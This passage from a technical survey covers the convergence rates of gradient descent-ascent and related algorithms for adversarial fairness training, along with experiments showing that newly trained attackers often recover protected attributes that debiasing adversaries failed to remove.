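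With equal step sizes, however, SGDA can circle the minimum forever. The term √2·w·a makes w and a rotate around each other, and −‖a‖² damps the rotation. Ha chooses R so that, while b lags, the last term restores exactly the energy that the damping removes. b always lags because it moves no faster than the other weights. On this orbit w stays at distance 1 from the minimum, and any run that starts close enough to the orbit keeps ‖∇Φ‖ at ½ or more.

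Rescaling the variables extends the example to other step-size ratios. The rescaled game replaces f(w,u) with a multiple of f(w/s, u/(s√ρ)), where s sets the scale of w. A run with ratio ρ on the rescaled game follows the same path as a run with equal steps on the original. If the multiple keeps the mixed curvature between w and u at order ℓ, the adversary's own curvature falls to order ℓ/√ρ, which makes the condition number of order √ρ. So for every ratio up to some constant times κ², there is a game with condition number κ on which SGDA never gets near a stationary point. The theorem holds for both update orders and every non-increasing schedule of step sizes fixed in advance, even with exact gradients.

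This game is not strongly concave in the adversary's weights. Strong concavity requires the gradient to change against the direction of movement by at least μ times the distance moved, but between any two points on the orbit, the adversary's gradient changes only perpendicular to the line joining them.

No other choice of R would help, because f is linear in w. In any game that is linear in w and strongly concave in u, with a minimum of Φ at w = 0, the quantity

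ρ‖w‖² + ‖u − u*(0)‖²

falls along every path when the steps are small, until the adversary comes to rest. A cycle would have to return it to its starting value.

So Ha's theorem does not show that FERMI, or a logistic adversary with a ridge penalty, needs a ratio of order κ². Strongly concave adversaries are proven to need a ratio of order κ, while the guarantees that hold from any starting point use a ratio of order κ². These results don't settle whether a ratio between the two would be enough.

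### SGDA's rate is tight under the PŁ condition

Ha also proves that tuning cannot improve SGDA's rate under the PŁ condition. With a fixed ratio and non-increasing steps, reaching an ε-stationary point takes on the order of

κ²ℓΔ/ε² + κ⁴ℓΔσ²/ε⁴

steps, which matches the upper bound. The first term comes from the classifier's small steps and the second from the adversary's noise.

For the first term, the step sizes limit how far the classifier can move. The adversary's step size cannot stay above 8/ℓ, because SGDA would then diverge on the game (ℓ + μ)/4·(wu − u²). The classifier's step size is therefore at most 8/(ρℓ). If Φ is a long, straight slope with gradient G, the classifier travels at most 8TG/(ρℓ) in T steps, and Φ falls by at most 8TG²/(ρℓ). With a total available drop of Δ, the slope can last for the whole run with G² as large as about ρℓΔ/(8T). Getting the gradient below ε therefore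 takes at least about ρℓΔ/(8ε²) steps.

This argument does not involve the adversary, so it also holds for strongly concave games. SGDA with a ratio of order κ² needs on the order of κ²ε⁻² steps in those games.

For the second term, Ha uses a game in which random noise in the adversary's updates pushes the classifier consistently in one direction. Its core is

ℓ·w·a − (ℓ/2κ)·[a² + (a + b + δ)²],

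where w, a and b are single weights and δ is a disturbance. The best reply is a = κw and b = −κw − δ, so the adversary can cancel δ completely and Φ(w) = ½ℓκw² does not depend on it.

Cancelling the disturbance δ takes time, though. Suppose that δ appears when every weight is zero. At first both a and b fall below zero, and while a is negative the classifier moves away from its minimum. After about κ/(ℓη_u) steps b has cancelled δ, but by then w has moved by about κδ/ρ. The classifier moves slowly, so it needs ρ/κ² times as long to return.

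The disturbance comes from noise in the gradient of another adversary weight, s. The random error is +σ or −σ, which moves s by +η_uσ or −η_uσ. Ha makes δ depend on the squared sine of s, so both signs produce the same positive δ. Noise that averages to zero therefore always pushes in the same direction, by √κ·η_uσ. The factor √κ is possible because the squared term containing δ has the small weight ℓ/(2κ).

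Let S be the sum of the adversary's step sizes. The errors from these pushes keep the average squared gradient at least about κ⁴ℓσ²S/(ρT), and the straight slope keeps it at least about ρΔ/S. Larger steps raise the first bound and lower the second. The product of the two bounds is κ⁴ℓΔσ²/T, which doesn't depend on S or ρ, so the larger bound is at least the square root of that product. Setting this square root equal to ε² gives T = κ⁴ℓΔσ²/ε⁴.

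This game isn't strongly concave either, because b can compensate for many values of s, and each combination is a best reply. The κ⁴ term cannot carry over to strongly concave games in any case, because Lin and colleagues proved that large-batch SGDA needs only κ³ε⁻⁴ samples there, which is less than κ⁴ε⁻⁴ when κ is large.

Ha's lower bound does not cover step sizes that rise during training or are sometimes negative, so tuning of either kind might still do better than the bound.

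### What no gradient method can beat

*Complexity Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Min-Max Optimization* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2021) gives a different kind of lower bound, which applies to every method that starts from zero and changes a weight only after some gradient has had a nonzero entry for that weight. These methods include SGDA, momentum and most adaptive methods.

The hard function is a chain of weights in which each weight has zero slope until the previous one has moved. Each gradient is nonzero for at most one new weight, so the algorithm cannot reach an ε-stationary point until it has moved the weights along the chain. Each link needs a drop in Φ of order ε²/ℓ, so a total drop of Δ allows about ℓΔ/ε² links. This is the lower bound for ordinary training without an adversary. Li and colleagues build a chain with a badly conditioned adversary, which raises the bound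 to √κ·ℓΔ/ε² exact gradients. A separate 2020 algorithm by Lin, Jin and Jordan matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, using several nested loops.

Noise slows progress along the chain. Suppose the slope of the next weight is g, but each sample gives an estimate of g/p with probability p and zero otherwise. This estimate is unbiased and has variance g²(1 − p)/p, so keeping the variance below σ² requires p to be at least about g²/σ². If g is of order ε, each link takes about σ²/ε² samples, and the whole chain takes ℓΔσ²/ε⁴. An algorithm that relies only on unbiased gradients with bounded variance therefore cannot improve on the ε⁻⁴ rate, with or without an adversary.

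Li and colleagues add a factor of κ^(1/3) to the noise term, which gives a lower bound of order √κ·ε⁻² + κ^(1/3)σ²ε⁻⁴. SGDA's rate is κ³ε⁻⁴. Ignoring constants, its ε⁻⁴ term is 40 times larger than the lower bound's for κ = 4 and about 210,000 times larger for κ = 99. These are the smallest condition numbers possible for FERMI when the lender approves 20% and 1% of applicants, respectively.

*Tight Stochastic Condition-Number Dependence in Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhou, 2026) narrows this gap by raising the lower bound. In Zhou's chain, the next link first appears in the adversary's gradient, with a size of only about ε/√κ. By the calculation above, each link then takes κσ²/ε² samples, and the lower bound becomes √κ·ε⁻² + κσ²ε⁻⁴.

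The SAPD+ algorithm repeatedly solves a penalised version of the game with an accelerated inner algorithm. It reaches κε⁻⁴ when stationarity is measured with the Moreau envelope, and Zhou proves a matching lower bound for that measure. SGDA's extra factor of κ² therefore comes from its proof or from SGDA itself, not from the problem.

These lower bounds depend on functions with many weights. Li and colleagues' chain has on the order of ε⁻² weights, or about 10,000 at ε = 0.01, so the bound has little bearing on a logistic regression with 122 weights.

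Under the PŁ condition, the problem itself is harder. With exact gradients, *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-PŁ Minimax Optimization* (2026) raises the lower bound from √κ·ε⁻² to κε⁻². The same difference appears in ordinary minimisation, where accelerated methods need about √κ steps on strongly convex functions for each fixed improvement in accuracy. On PŁ functions, the best possible is about κ steps, which plain gradient descent achieves.

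### Smoothed-AGDA

Smoothed-AGDA is a small modification of SGDA that comes much closer to these limits. It keeps a third set of numbers, z, which follows the classifier's weights slowly, and penalises the classifier for moving away from it. Each iteration has three updates:

1. w ← w − η_w·(estimate of ∇_w f(w,u) + 2ℓ(w − z))
2. u ← u + η_u·(estimate of ∇_u f at the new w)
3. z ← z + β·(w − z), where β is a small constant

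The extra term in the first update is the gradient of the penalty ℓ‖w − z‖². Since f curves downwards in w by at most ℓ, adding this penalty makes the objective strongly convex in w, so the game is much better behaved for a fixed z. *High-probability complexity guarantees for nonconvex minimax problems* (2024) describes the algorithm as an inexact proximal point method, which approximately solves the penalised game while gradually moving z, the centre of the penalty.

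In the small game from the beginning, with η_w = η_u = 0.5, a penalty of 1.2(w − z)² and β = 0.05, the iterates shrink by 5% per step, more than twice as fast as SGDA at the best ratio in the table. Without the penalty, the same step sizes make them grow by 20% per step.

The penalty removes one of SGDA's two factors of κ. One factor comes from the curvature of Φ, which can be of order κℓ, and the other from the adversary's slow response. Smoothed-AGDA in effect descends on the Moreau envelope, whose curvature is only of order ℓ. The slow variable is now z, which moves more slowly than the players by a factor of order κ instead of SGDA's κ². Yang and colleagues give the adversary a step 48 times smaller than the classifier's. Under the PŁ condition, they prove a rate of κε⁻² with exact gradients, which is optimal by the 2026 lower bound, and a rate of κ²ε⁻⁴ with one sample per step.

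The analysis behind this rate bounds ∇f, so a final stage has to convert the result into a bound on ∇Φ. Ha calculates that this stage takes on the order of κ⁴σ²ε⁻²·log κ samples, which is negligible only if ε is small compared with 1/κ. With ε = 0.01 and every other constant equal to 1, κ has to be below about 45.

The proof's constants are also very conservative. At the largest step size the proof allows, z moves only 1/(230,400κ) of the way to w per step, whereas 1/20 works well in the small game.

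### Damped extragradient steps

An extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original point. This helps when the players' updates circle the solution. On f = w·u with step sizes of 0.1, simultaneous gradient descent-ascent increases the distance from the solution by 0.5% per step, while extragradient reduces it by 0.5%.

*Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex–(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization* presents SPDE, an algorithm that combines this with the moving penalty from Smoothed-AGDA and damped momentum in the adversary's update. As in ordinary accelerated methods, momentum reduces the slowdown caused by a badly conditioned adversary from κ to √κ. SPDE needs about √κ·ε⁻² steps, with three batches of about √κ·ε⁻² samples per step. Its total of κε⁻⁴ samples matches SAPD+'s rate, and SPDE achieves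 this without nested loops.

The theorem has explicit constants, so we can compare its bound numerically with SGDA's. With κ = 4, ε = 0.1 and everything else equal to 1, the theorem's settings for SPDE are 14 billion steps, each with three batches of 4.3 trillion samples, or about 2 × 10²³ gradients in total. The bound for large-batch SGDA at the same settings is 858 million. With these constants, SPDE's guarantee is better only when κ exceeds about 59 million. This does not mean that SPDE is slow in practice, because the proof is not designed to keep the constants small. But a developer can't choose between the algorithms from the order of their rates alone.

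The dependence on ε improves more when the adversary's problem is concave but not strongly concave, as it is with Lagrange multipliers. SPDE needs ε⁻⁶ samples to make the gradient of the Moreau envelope small, whereas SGDA needs ε⁻⁸. SPDE needs ε⁻⁵ samples to make ∇f small.

### Variance reduction and momentum

Getting below ε⁻⁴ requires an assumption that the noisy lower bound doesn't make. Variance-reduced methods evaluate the same sample at two successive points and use the difference to update an old gradient estimate:

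new estimate = old estimate + average over b people of [gradient at the new weights − gradient at the old weights].

If the weights have barely moved, the two gradients for any one person are nearly equal, and most of the noise cancels.

A rough count gives the rate, leaving out κ. Near an ε-stationary point, each step moves the weights by about ε/ℓ, so each person's gradient changes by about ε. Averaging these changes over b people adds about ε²/b to the variance of the gradient estimate at each step, or qε²/b over q steps. Keeping this total near ε² requires b = q. Every q steps, the algorithm also computes a fresh estimate from σ²/ε² people. A cycle of q steps therefore uses about σ²/ε² + q² samples. Setting q = σ/ε minimizes the average per step, at about 2σ/ε samples. With ε⁻² steps, the algorithm uses on the order of ε⁻³ samples.

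For this to work, each person's gradient must change gradually, at least in mean square:

E‖∇f(w,u;ξ) − ∇f(w′,u′;ξ)‖² ≤ ℓ²·‖(w,u) − (w′,u′)‖².

A smooth average loss does not guarantee that, when the weights move a distance s, the mean squared change in each person's gradient is at most a fixed multiple of s². With ReLU units, each person's loss has corners, which may disappear in the average over a large population. But when s is small, a share of people proportional to s crosses a corner, and their gradients jump. The mean squared change is then proportional to s, which is larger than any fixed multiple of s² for small enough s. Smooth activation functions avoid the problem as long as the weights stay bounded.

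The variance-reduced version of SPDE reaches a rate of κ^(3/2)ε⁻³ under this assumption. Earlier variance-reduced methods depend more heavily on κ. The rate is κ²ε⁻³ for the variance-reduced version of SAPD+ and κ³ε⁻³ for SREDA, which uses nested ascent loops. When the adversary is merely concave, variance reduction improves the rate for ∇f from ε⁻⁵ to ε⁻⁴·⁵ but leaves the ε⁻⁶ rate for the envelope unchanged.

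Some momentum methods get the same power of ε without periodic large batches. At every step, they mix the corrected old estimate with a small amount of the new gradient, so old errors fade. MSGDA, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, uses one sample per step, evaluated at two points. By Ha's calculation, it needs about (κ³ℓσ + κ⁴σ³)·ε⁻³ samples under the PŁ condition. It also requires every sample's gradient to be ℓ-Lipschitz, which is stricter than the mean-square condition. For the lender's adversary, where κ = 99, the κ⁴ factor could easily outweigh the better dependence on ε. At σ = 1, MSGDA's κ⁴ε⁻³ is lower than Smoothed-AGDA's κ²ε⁻⁴ only if ε is below 1/κ², or about 0.0001.

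Another momentum method, by Cai, Alghunaim and Sayed, drops the assumption about individual samples by correcting the momentum with products of the second-derivative matrix and a vector. It requires that the second derivatives of f not change abruptly and that the noise in their estimates have bounded variance. It also bounds the average gradient norm, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound on the average squared norm.

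### Training on a fixed dataset

Variance reduction is particularly useful for training on a fixed set of N records, which is the usual case in debiasing. SPIDER-GDA, by Lesi Chen, Boyuan Yao and Luo Luo (2022), computes the exact gradient about every √N steps and updates it with batches of about √N records in between. Under the PŁ condition, and if each record's loss is smooth, it needs on the order of

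N + √N·κ²ε⁻²

gradients. With Adult's 32,561 records, κ = 4, ε = 0.1 and every other constant equal to 1, this is about 320,000 gradients, or 10 passes over the data. Gradient descent-ascent with exact gradients at every step would need about 52 million, or 1,600 passes, by the same kind of count.

Most training code goes through the records in shuffled order instead of drawing a fresh random sample at each step. Cho and Yun (2023) analysed SGDA with shuffling and proved a bound of order Nκ²ε⁻² + √N·κ³σε⁻³. This bound grows as ε⁻³ when ε is small, compared with ε⁻⁴ for fresh samples. For moderate ε the first term dominates, and it is the same as for exact gradients.

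### Choosing steps without knowing the constants

All these step sizes depend on ℓ and μ, which developers rarely know. In ordinary training, a line search solves this problem by trying a large step and halving it until the loss falls enough. That does not work directly in a min-max game, because f is a poor guide to progress and Φ takes a lot of computation to evaluate.

Ma, Xiao and Zhang (2026), in *Line-search and Adaptive Step Sizes for Nonconvex-strongly-concave Minimax Optimization*, found a substitute that is easy to compute:

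h(w,u) = f(w,u) + (β/2)·‖∇_u f(w,u)‖², with β > 1/μ.

By strong concavity, f is at most ‖∇_u f‖²/(2μ) below Φ. The extra term in h is at least as large as this gap, so h is never below Φ, and it equals Φ when the adversary plays its best reply. Minimising h over both w and u therefore has the same solutions as the min-max problem. In the small game with β = 20, h is 2w² − ½wu + 0.05u², which is a bowl with its minimum at zero, while f curves downwards in both weights.

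The algorithm still takes ordinary descent and ascent steps on f, and uses h only to test whether a step is acceptable. Ma and colleagues show that the search never needs to make the classifier's step smaller than the adversary's by more than a factor of order κ². It finds that ratio without κ as an input, and accepts larger steps where the game allows them. A second version also estimates μ. The number of iterations grows as ε⁻². In experiments on robust regression, the method outperformed standard two-time-scale descent-ascent.

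The guarantee assumes exact gradients, iterates that stay in a bounded region, and a function that is three times continuously differentiable. A debiasing run with minibatches and ReLU units violates the first and third assumptions and may also violate the second.

An adaptive variant of MSGDA, which rescales gradients much as Adam does, has the same order of complexity as the original. However, Ha points out that its bound applies to the rescaled gradient, which can be small even when ∇Φ is not, if the optimiser divides by large numbers. Bounding ∇Φ itself requires an upper limit on those numbers.

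Gao and Liu address the case where no fixed smoothness constant ℓ exists. They assume that between two nearby points the gradient changes by at most (L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖) times the distance, so the bound grows with the gradient. Each player has separate constants. The function e^w satisfies this condition even though its curvature has no upper limit.

In this algorithm, the classifier moves a fixed distance η_w at every step, in the direction of an average of recent gradients. The adversary's best reply then moves by at most κη_w per step, however steep f becomes, so the adversary can stay close to its best reply. With a constant batch size, the average of ‖∇Φ‖ over the run falls below ε with probability 1 − δ after about ε⁻⁴·log(1/(εδ)) gradients. An earlier analysis of SGDA under this condition needed batches of order ε⁻², and its bound grew as δ⁻⁴.

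This rate requires stronger assumptions about the noise. The error in the classifier's gradient must never exceed a fixed size, and large errors in the adversary's gradient must be as rare as under a normal distribution. The adversary must also start close to its best reply, which in practice means training it alone first. The rate worsens to about ε⁻⁷ for a guarantee on the expected gradient instead of one that holds with high probability.

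### The algorithms side by side

The table lists the number of single-sample gradients each method needs when noise dominates, omitting logarithms and all constants other than κ, ε and N. The last two columns give the factor by which the bound grows when κ doubles or ε halves.

| Method | Assumptions beyond smooth f | Batch size | What becomes small | Gradients | κ doubles | ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
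| SGDA, large batches | strongly concave | κε⁻² | ∇Φ | κ³ε⁻⁴ | 8 | 16 |
| SGDA, single samples | strongly concave | 1 | ∇Φ | κ³ε⁻⁵ | 8 | 32 |
| SGDA, single samples | PŁ | 1 | ∇Φ | κ⁴ε⁻⁴ | 16 | 16 |
| Smoothed-AGDA | PŁ | 1 | ∇f, then ∇Φ | κ²ε⁻⁴ | 4 | 16 |
| SPDE | strongly concave, bounded U | √κ·ε⁻² | ∇f or envelope | κε⁻⁴ | 2 | 16 |
| Normalised momentum (Gao and Liu) | strongly concave, generalised smoothness, light-tailed noise | 1 | ∇Φ, with high probability | ε⁻⁴ | not stated | 16 |
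| MSGDA | PŁ, each sample's gradient Lipschitz | 1 | ∇Φ | κ⁴ε⁻³ | 16 | 8 |
| Variance-reduced SPDE | strongly concave, bounded U, mean-square smooth samples | large at refreshes, smaller between | ∇f or envelope | κ^(3/2)ε⁻³ | 2.8 | 8 |
| SPIDER-GDA | PŁ, N records with smooth losses | √N, with N at refreshes | ∇Φ | N + √N·κ²ε⁻² | up to 4 | up to 4 |
| Line search | strongly concave, exact gradients, bounded iterates | N | ∇f and ∇Φ | Nε⁻² | not stated | 4 |
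| Lower bound (bounded variance only) | strongly concave | any | ∇Φ | κε⁻⁴ | 2 | 16 |

The rows do not all use the same convergence measure, and part of SPDE's advantage over SGDA comes from the more lenient envelope measure. This part is minor for small ε, because finding a nearby point where ‖∇Φ‖ is at most ε takes only on the order of ε⁻² extra samples.

For a debiasing run, the κ column may matter more than the ε column, because a developer can accept a moderate ε, but κ depends on the adversary and the data. If ℓ stays the same, lowering the lender's approval rate from 20% to 1% in FERMI multiplies the large-batch SGDA bound by 8,000, Smoothed-AGDA's by 400 and SPDE's by 20.

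## What a stationary point says about fairness, and what experiments show

The convergence theorems concern the slope of Φ. At an exact stationary point the slope is zero. Since ∇Φ(w) is the gradient of f against the best adversary u*(w), this means

∇L_P(w) = α·∇_w L_A(w,u*(w)).

When the equation holds, any small change in the weights that lowers the prediction loss by 0.001 also lowers the best adversary's loss by 0.001/α, and the two effects on Φ cancel. The equation does not limit the adversary's success or the gap in approval rates.

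### Fair, unfair and useless stationary points

When a classifier's output is independent of Z, a smooth penalty such as ERMI is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient is therefore zero, and ∇Φ(w) equals ∇L_P(w). Unless ∇L_P(w) is also zero, gradient descent moves away from the fair classifier. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so with the plain update and a finite fairness weight, training can settle at an exactly fair classifier only if that classifier also minimizes the prediction loss.

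Celis and Keswani saw something like this in their runs with the plain update, where the statistical rate was high in the first steps and then dropped quickly. Their update gives the adversary's term the wrong sign, so this is not a clean test.

A stationary point can also be fair but useless. Suppose a network with tanh hidden units has all its weights at zero and an output bias that makes everyone's score the overall share of positive labels. The gradients of the prediction loss and the penalty are then both zero, so the point is stationary for every α. Training can end at a similar point. AIF360's implementation of adversarial debiasing predicted a low income for everyone on three of Celis and Keswani's altered versions of Adult, the ones in which the label correlates most strongly with sex.

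If the adversary is unrestricted, a stationary point can instead reveal Z completely. Suppose a lender knows only each applicant's group and scores everyone at their group's true repayment rate, 0.3 or 0.1. This is the most accurate classifier, so ∇L_P is zero. The adversary can read everyone's group from the score, so the mutual information is at its maximum, and it stays there under any small change that keeps the two scores different. The classifier is therefore a local minimum of Φ for every α. FERMI's adversary avoids this problem because ERMI falls steadily as the two average scores approach each other.

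The size of ε doesn't tell us how fair a classifier is either. If a developer records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the weight on income becomes 1,000 times larger and the slope of the loss with respect to that weight becomes 1,000 times smaller. The classifier makes the same predictions, but it may now count as ε-stationary when it did not before.

The value of Φ tells a developer more about fairness than its slope does. Let w₀ be a classifier that gives everyone the same score, so its ERMI is zero. Any classifier w with Φ(w) ≤ Φ(w₀) satisfies L_P(w) + λ·ERMI(w) ≤ L_P(w₀), and since L_P is never negative,

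ERMI(w) ≤ L_P(w₀)/λ.

On Adult, the best constant score has a log loss of about 0.55 nats, so with λ = 100 the bound on ERMI is 0.0055. The inequalities in the convergence proof show that, with exact gradients, Φ never rises above its starting value by more than ℓδ₀/(8κ), where δ₀ is the adversary's squared distance from its best reply at the start. So if a developer starts from a constant classifier and first trains the adversary alone, the bound holds approximately at every later step, whether or not the run has reached a stationary point. Lowy and colleagues note that FERMI needs more iterations when λ is large.

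They also say that FERMI can reach any trade-off between fairness and accuracy through the choice of λ. A footnote limits this claim to cases where an approximate stationary point is also an approximate minimiser, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

### From ERMI to an approval gap

For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, ERMI determines the approval gap exactly. Let π be the share of people in group 1, r₀ and r₁ the two approval rates, d = r₁ − r₀ the gap, and p = πr₁ + (1 − π)r₀ the overall approval rate. Then r₁ = p + (1 − π)d, so the share of people who are in group 1 and approved is

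πr₁ = πp + π(1 − π)d.

Independence would give πp. The other three combinations of group and decision differ from their values under independence by the same amount, π(1 − π)d, with a plus or minus sign. ERMI is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the value under independence:

ERMI = π²(1 − π)²d² · [1/(πp) + 1/((1 − π)p) + 1/(π(1 − p)) + 1/((1 − π)(1 − p))].

The bracket equals 1/(π(1 − π)·p(1 − p)), which leaves

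d² = ERMI · p(1 − p)/(π(1 − π)).

For the lender who approves 30% of one group and 10% of an equally large one, ERMI is 0.0625, p is 0.2 and π is 0.5. The formula gives d² = 0.0625 × 0.16/0.25 = 0.04, so the gap is 0.20, which matches the difference between the two approval rates.

The same ERMI can hide very different gaps. The table shows the gap for an ERMI of 0.01.

| Overall approval rate | Smaller group's share | Approval gap (points) |
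|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10.0 |
| 20% | 50% | 8.0 |
| 5% | 50% | 4.4 |
| 20% | 10% | 13.3 |
| 20% | 1% | 40.2 |

In the last row, the lender approves about 20% of the majority and 60% of the minority, or the reverse with a different p. This gap adds very little to the penalty because the minority is so small. A developer who cares about the gap itself would have to raise λ as the smaller group shrinks.

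The formula also gives the gap at a stationary point. Suppose that widening the gap lowers the prediction loss by b per unit, with p fixed. The two pulls balance at

d = b·p(1 − p)/(2λπ(1 − π)).

With b = 0.1, λ = 1 and p = 0.2, the gap is 3.2 points for groups of equal size and 8.9 points if one group makes up 10% of the population. With b = 0.5 and equal groups, the gap is 16 points.

If the lender applies a cut-off to the scores, the formula still holds for the ERMI of the resulting decisions, but FERMI does not penalise that quantity.

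### A new adversary often finds what the old one missed

An adversary that does no better than chance during training may have nothing left to find, or it may be out of date.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested which of the two it was. They trained a recurrent network to turn each tweet into a representation and predict from it either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary with one hidden layer tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the representation. The race labels are proxies based on dialect. Each dataset had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 for evaluation, with both groups equally common, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

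Elazar and Goldberg trained both players with a gradient-reversal layer. The layer passes the representation to the adversary unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the encoder learns to increase the adversary's loss. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the same attribute as the adversary.

In the race and sentiment experiment, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes over the data. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested an attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets as the adversary, and its accuracy was 56.0%. With 10,000 test tweets, this is about 12 standard errors above chance.

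The attacker's 56% accuracy matters to anyone who builds another classifier on the representation. If the two groups are the same size and a lender used the attacker's guesses as its decisions, the groups' approval rates would differ by 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

The table collects this experiment and two later ones. Each entry is the accuracy of a newly trained attacker.

| Experiment | What the attacker sees | Chance | No adversary in training | With adversary |
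|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and Goldberg, race (sentiment task) | representation | 50% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Elazar and Goldberg, race (mention task) | representation | 50% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Elazar and Goldberg, gender | representation | 50% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Elazar and Goldberg, age | representation | 50% | 59.4% | 57.3% |
| Han and colleagues, race | hidden layer | 50% | 85.6% | 84.3% |
| Han and colleagues, race | output | 50% | 70.1% | 61.5% |
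| Knobbout, sentiment of film reviews | representation | 50% | 81% | 69% |

Since the adversary and the attacker had the same architecture and the same data, neither a lack of capacity nor a lack of examples can explain the difference between them. Elazar and Goldberg also checked whether the encoder had overfit, hiding race only in the tweets it had trained on. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the rest. The attackers still reached between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the encoder had not fully hidden race in the training tweets either.

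That leaves the training process. The adversary had to track an encoder that changed at every step, while the attacker trained on a fixed one. The convergence proof for SGDA limits the adversary's lag by slowing the classifier, but the gradient-reversal objective does not include this slowdown. Alternatively, the adversary, a neural network, may have got stuck in a poor local optimum that a new random start avoided.

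Stronger adversaries helped only partly. Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, weights of up to 5 on the adversary's gradient, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the main task failed to train. At weight 5, the sentiment classifier also stayed at chance accuracy.

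They then made the data more realistic by pairing each sentiment mostly with one race, in an 80 to 20 ratio. The attacker's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with the standard one. All the larger adversaries were less effective, and attackers' accuracy against them was between 63.8% and 69.4%.

*Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) proposed a way to reduce the redundancy in such ensembles. It trains three adversaries on the classifier's last hidden layer and penalises them for learning similar features. The main task was again to predict the sentiment of tweets, with race and sentiment correlated in the training data but not in the test data. The results are averages over ten runs.

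Han and colleagues compared their own method, an ensemble of adversaries, with one ordinary adversary. The ordinary adversary reduced the gap in true positive rates from 31.8 points to 13.0, and the ensemble reduced it to 8.4. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to about 74%, because the correlation that the adversary discouraged the classifier from using did not help it predict the test data.

The adversary was meant to hide race in the hidden layer, but a linear attacker still recovered race from that layer 84.3% of the time, compared with 85.6% without an adversary. The output nevertheless became much fairer. Part of the explanation is that the pretrained language model that supplied the inputs stayed frozen. Han and colleagues conclude that none of the methods offers meaningful privacy.

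The output also still leaked information about group membership. An accuracy of 61.5% in predicting the group from the output, with balanced groups, means that the shares of the two groups above some cut-off differ by about 23 percentage points.

Results for images look better in at least one case. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) reports that an adversarial critic effectively removes gender information from the intermediate layers of an image classifier.

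### Choosing the adversary, and choosing the test

*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (Knobbout, 2022) explains why neither a weak nor a strong adversary works well in practice. A weak adversary gives the encoder large gradients that point in uninformative directions, while a very strong one gives it gradients close to zero, as in the example of the lender who knows only the group.

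Knobbout's method scales each player's update by how well the adversary is doing. When the adversary is near chance, it has little effect on the encoder's updates while it continues to train. When the adversary is accurate, the method pauses its updates and trains the encoder against it. After a while, the method freezes the encoder and trains another adversary on top of it.

In one experiment, the attribute to hide was whether a film review was positive. After training with a standard adversarial method, a new neural attacker could still predict the attribute with 69% accuracy when the adversary was a neural network, and 65% when it was a logistic regression. Knobbout suggests that the weaker adversary worked better because it converges faster. But the results varied by 12 to 13 points between runs, so ten runs are too few to establish the difference. Three rounds of Knobbout's method reduced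 the attacker's accuracy to 53%, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

The other experiment shows how a weak test can mislead. The task was to hide whether an image of a handwritten digit shows an 8. Always guessing "no" is right 90% of the time. After one round of the new method, a logistic regression attacker was only 91% accurate, but a neural attacker was 98% accurate, compared with 99% for an encoder trained without an adversary. Three rounds lowered the neural attacker's accuracy to 93%.

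An attacker that succeeds in predicting the protected attribute proves that the best adversary can predict it too, because the best adversary must do at least as well as any attacker with the same information. An attacker's failure is not conclusive, since a better attacker might succeed.

### Training data and new data

FERMI's main theorem, like other guarantees for training on a fixed dataset, concerns the gradient on the training records. On 166,000 tweets that neither the encoder nor the adversary had seen, the accuracy of Elazar and Goldberg's attacker rose from 56.0% to 59.7%, which raises the largest gap the attacker could produce from 12 points to 19.

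Kliachkin and colleagues compared training and test results for fairness-constrained networks that predicted whether a person's income was above $50,000. They had not invented any of the constrained methods. They used census records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma, with 80% for training and 10% each for tuning and testing. The protected attribute was race, coded as white or non-white, and the constraint kept the two groups' average losses close together. They ran each algorithm ten times.

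Two of the algorithms, the augmented Lagrangian method (ALM) and SSL-ALM, are multiplier games. ALM adds a squared penalty on the violation to the usual multiplier term. SSL-ALM also penalises the distance between the classifier's weights and their running average, which is the idea behind Smoothed-AGDA. Stochastic Ghost computes each step by solving a small constrained problem. The switching subgradient method reduces the loss while the constraint holds and reduces the violation when it does not. The table converts their fairness measure, which is half the approval gap when there are two groups, into points.

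| Method | Gap, training data | Gap, test data | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| no fairness constraint | 19.0 | 19.6 | 20.9% |
| fixed penalty on the accuracy difference | 18.2 | 18.2 | 21.1% |
| switching subgradient | 19.2 | 20.6 | 21.2% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 16.4 | 17.2 | 23.9% |
| ALM | 16.6 | 11.6 | 24.4% |
| SSL-ALM | 14.8 | 16.6 | 22.3% |

The gap changes by less than 2 points between training and test data for every method except ALM. The larger problem is that even the successful methods leave a wide approval gap, because equal average losses do not imply equal approval rates. The gap in the labels is about 10 points. The switching method satisfied its constraint best, yet its approval gap was slightly wider than with no constraint.

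A second experiment used data from Virginia, with marital status (five values) as the protected attribute. Training with a fixed penalty met all the constraints on the training data but eventually violated the one for divorced people on the test data. The constrained methods stayed within the limits.

The size of the test set also limits how small a gap anyone can detect. For yes-or-no decisions, the number of records times ERMI is the usual chi-square statistic, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time if the decisions are independent of the group. With an approval rate of 20% and a third of the people in one group, a gap below about 1.3 points on Adult's 16,281 test records is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For a test set of 1,792 records, as in the Oklahoma experiment, the limit would be about 3.9 points.

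### Comparisons on Adult

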